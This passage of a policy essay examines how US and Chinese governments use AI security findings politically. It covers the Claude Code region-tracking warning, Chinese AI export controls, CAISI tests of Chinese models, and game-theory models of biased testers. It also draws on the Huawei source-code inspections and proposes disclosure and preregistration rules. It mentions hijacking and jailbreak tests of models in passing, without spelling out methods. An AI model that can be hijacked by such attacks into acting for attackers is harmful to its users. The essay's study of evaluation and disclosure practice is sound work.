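The summons did not ban the chip, but officials then reportedly discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work. Nvidia had said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the August–October 2025 quarter if political conditions allowed, but it sold only about $50 million worth. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is not known how much of the shortfall came from the security claim.

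### Claude Code, 2026

The evidence against Claude Code is much firmer. Claude Code is a program that developers install on their computers so that Anthropic's models can write and repair software for them. In early July 2026 a Reddit post alleged that Anthropic had hidden code in the program to identify users in China, according to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. On 8 July the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning about a "security backdoor". According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the warning was that a built-in monitoring mechanism could send a user's region and identity markers to remote servers without consent.

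The ministry listed the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, but the news accounts mention no recorded traffic or test method. Anthropic had already confirmed the main point through an engineer, Thariq Shihipar, who wrote that the code was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that the company was removing it (quoted in CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). After the ministry's warning, Anthropic added that users in China had never been authorised to use the program (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That may justify blocking those users, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Anthropic collected information secretly.

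"Backdoor" is a misleading word for this, however. Programmers normally use it for a hidden way into a system, but the ministry described hidden data collection and did not claim that Anthropic could take over a user's computer. The ministry's advice was more measured than its language, since it told users to uninstall the affected versions or update to one without the code.

Alibaba's ban went further, because it covered the whole program. Alibaba told employees about the ban the week before the ministry's warning, and it took effect on 10 July, two days after the warning. Xiao's account puts the warning first, but the ministry can't have prompted Alibaba's decision by publishing its finding, though it may have encouraged other companies to do the same. Nobody has published figures for how many Chinese users gave up Claude Code.

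### A proposal to control China's own models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. They would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The six include AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

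The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third depends on rankings by Chinese and foreign testers, which may include rankings for safety. A Chinese developer whose model did very well in a foreign safety test could therefore need a licence to export the model.

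The ministries left large exceptions. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases could get automatic licences. Foreigners could still use a controlled model through its developer's online service, but installing it on foreign infrastructure would count as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

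According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry argued that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such technology against sensitive systems, and that controls would help to keep AI under human control. The ministry did not cite a published evaluation. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called the proposal "more than routine maintenance" and noted that it targets industries where China has a growing edge. Both safety and commercial advantage could be real motives. A ban on exporting attack software fits the safety argument well, while requiring a licence for any model above a certain size also protects commercial secrets.

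The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register before they export anything on the draft list. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites an account run by China's state broadcaster.

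Developers have also become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of their recent models, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. The proposed export ban is probably not the only reason, since Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in August. If more companies keep their weights private, American testers will lose the easy access they have had to China's best models.

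### The two systems compared

The table compares the three Chinese cases with the DeepSeek order and with the American letter that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Case | Published method | Chance to reply | Treatment of domestic products | Fit between finding and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | None | During the review, in private | No published review of a Chinese memory maker | Impossible to judge without a stated flaw |
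| Nvidia H20 | None | At the summons | No published test of Chinese AI chips | Weak, since officials showed only that tracking was possible |
| Claude Code | Versions and behaviour, but no test record | In public, afterwards | No published comparison with Chinese coding tools | Good for the advice to update, weak for a complete ban |
| DeepSeek order | Reasons, but not the recommendation behind them | A written objection and an appeal | A separate data rule covers all suppliers | Good for the app, weaker for copies on American servers |
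| Fable and Mythos letter | None | In talks after the cut-off | The measure applied to American models | Impossible to judge without a stated reason |

The United States does better on published methods, mainly because of CAISI. China has published nothing about an American model comparable to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which gives the model's scores, the test settings and the limits of the evaluation. But DHS did not cite CAISI's tests in its published case against DeepSeek, so the better evidence did not necessarily lead to a better-supported measure.

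American law also gives a foreign company a clearer way to object. DeepSeek could take its case to a federal court, but Micron had no comparable prospect of getting a Chinese court to examine the evidence. China was more open about export controls. The Chinese ministries published their draft and gave the public a month to comment, while the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter.

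Both governments also use their powers on domestic companies. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, two days after Didi sold shares in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. China's registration tests apply almost entirely to Chinese developers. Like CAISI's narrative test, they score a model's political answers. But a developer that fails the Chinese test can't offer its service to the public, whereas CAISI's scores have no automatic legal effect.

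A security finding is least suited to justify a trade measure when the government announced the inquiry as a countermeasure. In August 2026 China opened its first national-security investigation under its foreign trade law, into printers and copiers. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese analysis, lists the investigation among five measures that the commerce ministry described as necessary retaliation for American import restrictions. Some printers may well have dangerous flaws, but buyers abroad will find it hard to believe the findings of an investigation that began as retaliation.

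### A market that was already closed

One objection to comparing the two countries is that a Chinese finding about an American AI model changes very little, because China's registration rules had excluded American models long before anyone found a flaw in one. China had never approved Claude for public use, OpenAI doesn't offer its services there, and Apple uses Alibaba's AI on the iPhones it sells in China. DeepSeek, by contrast, had users across the United States, including in government, before agencies began to block it.

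The objection holds for official sales but not for actual use. Huang writes that Claude was popular with Chinese researchers and engineers, who reached it through foreign proxies, often at their employers' expense. Alibaba would have had no reason to ban Claude Code if none of its employees used it. The objection also doesn't apply to hardware, where Micron and Nvidia had large legal markets to lose.

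In China's defence, the registration rules apply to every public AI service, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose to exclude Chinese users themselves. Even if Beijing approved Claude, Anthropic's terms would keep most Chinese customers out. Chinese commentators also deny that their government's security checks are unusual. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports that Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said summoning Nvidia was in line with international practice. After the DeepSeek order became public, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, according to Boston 25 News.

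These replies are right that American companies' own restrictions partly explain their absence from China, but are less convincing about the tests. An American developer that wanted to enter the market would still have to train its model to give politically acceptable answers, and a model with excellent protection against hacking could fail on those answers alone.

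## Why political use of results can make rivals stop sharing

Xiao worries that security claims from both sides could undo the AI talks, and so assumes that political use of a finding changes what the other side does next. A state might withhold information its rival could use against it, stop believing the rival's test results, or respond with its own restriction. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect the first two reactions, but evidence from real cases is mixed.

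### When sharing is worth the risk

Suppose a state gains a benefit *B* from sharing its test results, perhaps because the rival's testers notice a fault before a criminal does. There is a probability *p* that the rival uses a finding against it, and that would cause a loss *L*. Sharing is worthwhile only if

*B* > *p* × *L*

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 100, the state should stay out once *p* passes 10 per cent, even though it would probably never suffer the loss.

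The state has to estimate *p* from the rival's past behaviour, so a few hostile uses can raise its estimate sharply. If the rival has used one of 20 shared findings against it, the state might put *p* at 5 per cent. If the rival then uses two of the next five, the estimate rises to 3 in 25, or 12 per cent, and the state stops sharing.

But this condition assumes that a state can avoid the risk by not sharing, which is often untrue. CAISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model and publish the results whether or not Beijing cooperates. A state therefore needs to weigh only the risk that sharing adds. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington restricts the model anyway, and sharing raises it to 35 per cent, the expected loss rises by only 5 and sharing is still worthwhile. For DeepSeek, sharing test results would probably have added little to the risk, since the published grounds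 for the order did not depend on them.

A closed American model is different. Chinese testers can learn much less about its weaknesses unless the developer gives them access, so nearly all the risk comes from sharing. But Anthropic and OpenAI have few legal sales in China to lose, so the main danger to them is that a Chinese finding puts off customers elsewhere.

The loss from the DeepSeek order itself may also be modest. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the order might have little effect on the worldwide use of Chinese open-source models. The newspaper also cited CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had handled more than 30 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter every week since February 2026. Chinese developers would lose much more from a ban that other governments copied or that covered private companies.

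A developer may also resist sharing even when it is good for the country. The government gains if a foreign laboratory helps it understand a dangerous model, but the developer loses customers if a rival uses the results politically.

Clear American or Chinese examples of withholding caused by a politicised finding are hard to find. Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership about ten months before China warned about Claude Code. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private after the Chinese government, not the US government, had proposed export controls. Outside AI, South African scientists kept reporting coronavirus variants after the Omicron travel bans.

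### What a biased verdict is worth

The effect on credibility is easier to calculate. Suppose that 30 per cent of models are unsafe. An honest tester calls 90 per cent of the unsafe models "unsafe", but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. A second tester runs the same tests, but half the time it ignores the result and says "unsafe" for political reasons. The table shows each tester's expected verdicts on 1,000 models.

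| Outcome | Honest tester | Biased tester |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model, verdict "unsafe" | 270 | 285 |
| Safe model, verdict "unsafe" | 70 | 385 |
| Safe model, verdict "safe" | 630 | 315 |
| Unsafe model, verdict "safe" | 30 | 15 |
| Chance that a model called "unsafe" really is | 79% | 43% |
| Chance that a model called "safe" is really unsafe | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Of the honest tester's 340 "unsafe" warnings, 270 are right, so a warning raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 30 to 79 per cent. The biased tester gives 670 warnings, of which 285 are right, so for a reader who knows about the bias, a warning raises the probability only to about 43 per cent.

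A "safe" verdict from the biased tester is as reliable as one from the honest tester, because the biased tester says "safe" only when it reports its result honestly. It says "safe" half as often as the honest tester, for safe and unsafe models alike, so the proportion of its "safe" verdicts that are wrong stays the same.

Chinese readers have a reason to take some CAISI results seriously even if they think the agency is hostile. CAISI reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than an American model on most of the benchmarks it compared. An agency that wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have had no reason to invent either result. American readers could treat a favourable Chinese finding about an American product the same way.

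A tester can cause much of the same damage without making a false statement. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with the honest tester's error rates, and publishes a warning if any test gives an "unsafe" result. A safe model has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one, because the chance of passing all five is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent. Almost every unsafe model will fail at least one too. A reader who sees only the failed test but knows how the tester chose it should put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 51 per cent, while a reader who doesn't know about the other four tests would put it at 79 per cent.

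These figures are for readers who know how biased the tester is. In practice, readers disagree about that. An American official may think CAISI is honest and a Chinese official may think it says "unsafe" regardless of the evidence, so the same report can convince the first but not the second. More reports of the same kind won't settle the disagreement unless the Chinese official has some way to check them.

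### Silence and claims that nobody can check

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom examined what buyers should infer when a seller who can prove a product's quality reveals only part of what they know. The same reasoning can be applied to AI developers. Suppose their safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If buyers assume that developers who don't publish their scores average 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Buyers then know that the rest average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until all but the very worst have published.

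The argument fails if developers lose something by publishing, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in separate papers in the early 1980s. Suppose that publishing a score exposes a developer to political attacks that damage its reputation as much as losing 20 points would. A developer with a score of 40 now gains nothing by publishing, because the attacks would reduce its reputation to that of a developer with 20, which is what buyers already assume silent developers average. Everyone below 40 therefore stays silent, including some developers whose models are mediocre rather than terrible. If the damage reaches 50 points, nobody publishes.

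This could help explain why Z.ai published no results on agent security for GLM-5.2, although the model later did well against known hijacking attacks. But Z.ai may not have run such tests, or may have thought its customers wouldn't care. Milgrom's argument also applies only if buyers know that the developer has a result to hide.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models claims that come with no proof. One side knows the facts and can send any message without penalty, and the other side decides what to do. Suppose the danger from an AI model lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The tester knows the value but wants the rival to react as though it were 5 points higher. If the tester names an exact figure, the rival will expect exaggeration and assume the true value is lower.

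In the standard version of the model, the tester can convey at most which of three ranges the danger falls in: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. If the true danger is about 13, the tester would like the rival to act as if it were 18. If told "low", the rival assumes about 7, the middle of the bottom range, and if told "medium", it assumes 30. Both are about equally far from 18, so the tester has no reason to lie. If the tester wants the rival to overreact by 25 points or more, it can't convey anything.

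This theory predicts vague public accusations between rivals, such as China's statement that Micron's products had "serious" problems. It also suggests that a rival does not need to trust the tester if it can check the evidence. A Chinese laboratory can repeat CAISI's public benchmarks, so the agency's reputation matters most for its private hijacking tests.

### Beijing's reaction to the DeepSeek order

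China's commerce ministry responded on 20 October 2026, the day after the DeepSeek order became public. According to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems*, the ministry accused Washington of using national security as a cover for suppressing Chinese companies. It said the order disregarded the understandings reached by the two presidents, and it called on the United States to revoke the order. It also asked Washington to "make good use of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism" to build trust and manage differences.

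The ministry threatened to take "all necessary measures" in response to any action that substantially harmed China's interests, but did not say what they would be. According to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, the US State Department had also sanctioned five Chinese entities the day the order became public. The department accused them of involvement in the theft of AI trade secrets, and the ministry objected in a separate statement.

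Much of this language was routine. In March 2025, when the press reported only that Washington was considering a DeepSeek ban on government devices, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning made almost the same objection as she did in October 2026 (Global Times, *China opposes overstretching concept of national security*, 2025). The appeal to an agreement between the two countries also had a precedent. In May 2025, when the US Commerce Department warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry said the guidance undermined the consensus from recent trade talks in Geneva and asked for more communication through the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs*, 2025).

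The new element was the AI dialogue. Beijing could have suspended it, or refused to continue unless the order was withdrawn, but instead asked Washington to use it. That is some evidence that a restriction doesn't automatically end cooperation. The request also benefited China, because it gave the ministry a place to complain about American restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep such disputes out of the technical talks.

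Retaliation remains a real possibility, but in the Micron and printer cases Beijing seems to have been responding to trade measures, not to a published safety evaluation. China's proposal to control exports of its own AI models isn't a good example of retaliation either, because it came a few days before the DeepSeek order became public, according to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

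The US may have harmed sharing more directly in March 2025, when the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on the Entity List. Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* quotes the academy's reply that it was a non-profit organisation that took part in international dialogues on AI safety. A few weeks earlier, its researchers had helped launch China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to talk to them, but lawyers would have to check whether any material for a joint test needs an export licence. Commerce did not base the listing on a safety evaluation, so it is an example of how political conflict can obstruct sharing even when nobody misuses test results.

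### What Huawei opened to British inspectors

Huawei's arrangement with the British government is the closest historical test of whether a firm will keep opening its technology to a suspicious foreign government. The Chinese company supplied equipment for British telephone and broadband networks. In November 2010, under the arrangement, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where inspectors could examine its source code.

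The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the technical work, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. From 2014 an oversight board reported annually to the government. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

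In July 2018 the board overseeing Britain's inspections of Huawei's software said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to its national security. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes two related problems. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of its source code. Huawei's builds, the process that translates source code into a working program, also gave inconsistent results, so the inspectors couldn't reliably turn the code they had into the same program that ran in British networks. They might therefore have been reading one version of the software while the networks ran another. A sealed AI test would use fingerprints of the model's weights to prevent this mismatch.

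In response to the complaint about missing code, Huawei delivered all the packages again by December 2017, three months early, and the inspectors found that the new ones contained more code. With the centre's help, Huawei also produced a repeatable build of one broadband product, but the next report noted that no British operator had been able to use that version.

That report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, was much harsher. It found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, some of them basic mistakes such as default passwords. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board had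 seen no detailed plan. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It still considered the centre part of the best way to manage the risk, and saw the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the inspections were working.

Others drew conclusions that suited them. The American law firm Skadden (2019) wrote that the findings strengthened US officials' concerns about Huawei. Huawei (2019) claimed the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. Neither conclusion followed completely from the evidence. Bad engineering makes a network easier for anyone to attack, but it doesn't show that Huawei spies for Beijing. The inspectors could hardly prove that there were no backdoors when they couldn't confirm that they had read the right code.

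Huawei kept cooperating even after it opened its code and a foreign government published the faults where rivals could quote them, which is the worst case for a Chinese executive. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, more than in either of the previous two years. Huawei still had a large market in Britain and would probably have lost it at once if it had refused inspections. A company with few British customers might have stopped cooperating.

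### Why Britain banned Huawei in 2020

Britain did not ban Huawei after either of the critical reports. In January 2020, ten months after ministers learned of the "serious and systematic defects", Prime Minister Boris Johnson's government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile networks (PoliticsHome, *Government u-turn on Huawei to cost £2bn and delay 5G rollout*).

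On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, cutting the company off from American technology for designing and making chips. The NCSC reviewed the consequences and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised that the sanctions made it too risky to keep Huawei in 5G. Huawei would have to replace the parts it could no longer get, and the British inspectors would face unfamiliar products. On 14 July the government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

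The UK government's press release, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, says that the decision to remove Huawei followed a review "in response to US sanctions". The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the government had changed its approach because the facts had changed, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*. The board's next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, states that the board had no input into that year's decisions.

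Politics probably influenced the ban too. Fortune (2020) describes it as a concession to pressure from Washington and many of Johnson's own MPs, while DW's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks* mentions growing tension with China over Hong Kong. The sanctions gave the government a technical reason for a ban that some of its supporters already wanted.

Without American sanctions, Britain would probably have kept the January policy for some time. The government already knew about the inspection findings when it let Huawei in, so they were not the main cause of the ban. They may have contributed indirectly, because the NCSC knew from the centre's work that Huawei managed its build process badly and was therefore poorly placed to redesign its products quickly.

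Opening its code did not cause Huawei's exclusion, so Chinese companies can conclude that the risk from sharing findings was smaller than it might appear. But a decade of inspections neither protected Huawei from a ban nor secured the market access it wanted. In terms of the participation condition, the case gives companies more reason to lower *B* than to raise *p*.

The inspections continued after the ban because Huawei's equipment would remain in British networks for years. The board's seventh report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, covers the centre's work in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the government made the ban legally binding by sending notices to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

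### The contacts that continued

The American and Chinese governments also kept talking after the DeepSeek order became public. Three weeks later, Bessent gave the speech in which he raised the exchange of testing practices. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and to show that two major countries could compete and still lead responsibly. The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Reuters, Bessent said the next day that competition over AI would not affect their understanding on human control of military decisions.

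This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that one politicised restriction is enough to stop talks. It is much weaker evidence about sharing because, as far as the public record shows, the two governments had not exchanged any test results before the order, so China had no exchange to cut off. Chinese laboratories may have become more cautious about what they would offer in a future exchange, but outsiders would not know if they had.

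The presidents also had other reasons to meet. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions a trade truce running until 10 January 2027 and Trump's hope for more farm exports. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that the two sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI or chip controls. The talks could also become harder to protect if restrictions accumulate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new curbs on AI chips would test the détente.

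Research contacts offer better evidence because they have a longer history. Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that joint research on AI governance intensified while the two governments grew further apart on policy. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, held five meetings starting in October 2023, including one in Shanghai in July 2025, four months after the United States blacklisted BAAI. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a statement in Singapore on priorities for safety research.

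According to Li, this is because researchers in both countries face the same technical risks, no established international body does the work for them, many of them know each other from earlier jobs, and private foundations pay for much of the work. Cooperation on climate change relied more on senior politicians and shrank when they withdrew their support.

Li's examples show that contacts continued, but they don't measure how much information passed between the two sides. The contacts mostly produced statements, papers and glossaries, which reveal little about any company's model. Under the participation condition, such work should survive because participants have little to lose. An exchange of weapons tests or records of failures would be harder to sustain. Li also admits that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and that Western researchers sometimes wonder whether a Chinese co-author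 is speaking freely.

The essay, written before the September 2026 agreement, suggested that the two governments might not set up any framework for AI cooperation under the current American administration. They set one up within months. But it would be unwise to be confidently optimistic about the effect of the DeepSeek order.

### Does mistrust come first?

Political use of results may be a symptom of mistrust more than a cause of it. Chen told CNA that the latest exchange reflected "the depth of strategic distrust" between the two governments. Officials who already regard the other country as a threat will readily restrict its products and be reluctant to share information with it. The restrictions and the reluctance to share would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

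The DeepSeek case supports this view, because American agencies began blocking the company's app months before CAISI published any tests of its models. If this view is right, forbidding officials to misuse test results would change little, because they would find another reason for the restriction.

Mistrust doesn't always lead states to use results politically. Britain set up a centre to inspect Huawei's equipment because it did not fully trust the company, and for years network operators used the inspectors' reports to manage faults. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions even though their governments suspected each other of cheating. In both cases, the two sides had agreed beforehand who would see the results and what they were for.

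Mistrust of a rival probably makes a government more likely to exaggerate a finding, and the exaggeration gives the rival more reason to mistrust it. The available cases can't show how strong each effect is, because relations between the United States and China deteriorated for many other reasons during the same years.

### The cost of ignoring a true finding

A government that dismisses every hostile finding as political also risks keeping an unsafe model. Suppose replacing a suspect model costs an agency 20, and an unsafe model would cause damage of 50. The agency should replace the model if the probability that it is unsafe is above 40 per cent. Without a test, the agency would estimate that probability at 30 per cent and keep the model. After a warning from the biased tester, it should raise its estimate to 43 per cent and replace the model, even though it knows the tester often exaggerates.

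Chinese agencies and companies that use DeepSeek's models face the same hijacking attacks as American ones. If they reject CAISI's results because of the tone of the press release, attackers can still exploit the weaknesses it found. British operators needed to repair the faults in Huawei's equipment regardless of what American officials said about them. China's warning about Claude Code was right on the main point, despite its misleading wording.

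A government can restrict a model because of an evaluation finding without politicising the result. If a model is much easier to hijack than the alternatives, an agency that handles medical records has a good reason not to use it as an agent, whatever the developer's nationality.

Governments could also be tempted to suppress an awkward result before a summit to keep the talks friendly. That would give buyers in both countries less reason to rely on a good score. If the tester in the earlier example reported "safe" in half of all cases, whatever the test found, the chance that a model it had cleared was really unsafe would rise from 4.5 to about 20 per cent.

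## Rules that allow a result to serve safety without serving as a trade weapon

Useful rules would let an agency protect itself, for example by no longer using an AI agent that test results show is easy to hijack, while making it harder for a government to justify banning everything the developer sells. Sharing results would have little point if governments could never act on them, but a rival has a good reason to keep its results to itself if a government may respond in any way it likes.

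Rules about testing help only when officials cite a test result as the reason for a decision. They would have made little difference to the DeepSeek order, for instance. A government that distrusts a supplier because of its nationality can say so without citing test results.

### Setting the standard before the test

Testers can announce in advance which tasks they will use, what score counts as a failure and what response a failure could support. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly required researchers to register a trial and its main outcome before enrolling the first patient. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of heart treatments. Of those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their outcomes. Registration may not explain the whole change,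 and it only works if somebody checks. Another team compared 67 published trials with their registrations and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned.

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results, but it did not say what score would justify a restriction. An official who already knows how a rival's model performs can set the pass mark just above its score. This is easy with open-weight models, because anyone can test them privately first. A pass mark for models not yet released would be harder to rig.

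A government that uses the same test on domestic models harms its own interests if it sets an unfair standard. In 2009 the United States banned clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, most of which were American. Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled in 2012 that this was unequal treatment of similar products, although they accepted that the ban had a genuine health purpose.

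An essay in Just Security proposes a single American standard for all models, open or closed, domestic or foreign. But American developers, who compete with Chinese ones, would help write it. The standard could cover "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as jailbreaks and hijacking, and American models are unlikely to fail the ideological part. The essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. A version published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also urges Washington to "go on offense" against China's AI developers, so they would hardly see the standard as neutral. China's registration test has a similar fault, because every developer gets the same questions but is graded on political answers.

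Each government could agree to publish a foreign model's score only alongside domestic scores on the same test. Both countries already test some of their own companies' models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) invites companies to register models for safety tests, then issues certificates and publicises results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

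### Time to reply and repair

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives companies 90 days to fix one, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the company meets the 90-day deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, which makes it hard for the company to suppress a report.

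CNAS (2026) proposes a 72-hour deadline for American assessments of new Chinese systems, which would leave the developer almost no time to reply, let alone retrain a model. The argument for speed is that companies start using a new model within days. Project Zero's disclosure policy offers a partial solution. Since July 2025, it has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. AI testers could similarly publish a score after two weeks and withhold the exact jailbreak for 90 days.

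The testers would also have to consider who else might read their private notice. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. That December, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, to the American foundation that maintains it, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. It is unclear whether the rules cover jailbreaks, but American testers would have to assume that a notice to Moonshot could reach the Chinese government. Chinese testers have a similar worry, because American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for their own use. A jailbreak written for one model often works on others, so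 testers should warn their own country's developers at the same time.

### Limiting what the recipient may do

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator may not use these reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the regulator to run it. The system has received more than two million reports.

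Under a similar rule for AI, a government could use a rival's incident report to protect its own networks but could not cite it in a trade measure or pass it to a competing company. It would need independently gathered evidence to impose a restriction. But if the report showed where to look in an open-weight model, officials who had read it could find the same fault in an afternoon and claim the discovery as their own. A promise by the president also wouldn't bind Congress, and no independent court could enforce a promise by the Chinese leadership. The limit would be most useful for records of a closed model's failures, where sharing adds the most risk under the participation condition.

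### Publishing together

After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to check its findings. The organisation's own team collected samples and sent them to laboratories in several countries, which confirmed the British identification of the chemical. In its published summary, the organisation did not say who had made the chemical. Russia still rejected the British accusation, but other governments no longer had to rely on Britain's word about which chemical was used.

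A joint AI report could be limited to the scores that both teams obtained, leaving each government to draw its own conclusions. However, either side could block an embarrassing result. To prevent this, the two sides could agree that if they have not approved a joint text within 30 days, each may publish its own with the full scores attached.

### Separating testers from trade officials

The European Food Safety Authority assesses whether a food or crop is safe, and politicians decide whether to allow it. In 2015, 17 European Union countries opted out of growing genetically modified maize that the authority had found safe. They may have had good reasons, such as public opinion or the effect on organic farmers, and they could act on them without changing the safety assessment.

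CAISI has less distance from politics, because the department it belongs to also controls exports. It would help if CAISI could publish without the approval of trade officials and if its press releases didn't quote a minister. An outside body could also do the evaluations instead. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Chinese developers would object that their competitors were evaluating their models.

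Testers who are kept out of decisions may have no influence on them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI was only peripherally involved when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president.

The Asia Society briefing, published in June 2026, finds that both governments have the gap that Xiao describes: the agencies that can test models lack the power to restrict them, while those with that power often lack the skill to test. In the United States, the problem extends beyond CAISI. The Energy Department and its laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 but have no general responsibility for AI. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has only a small staff for them.

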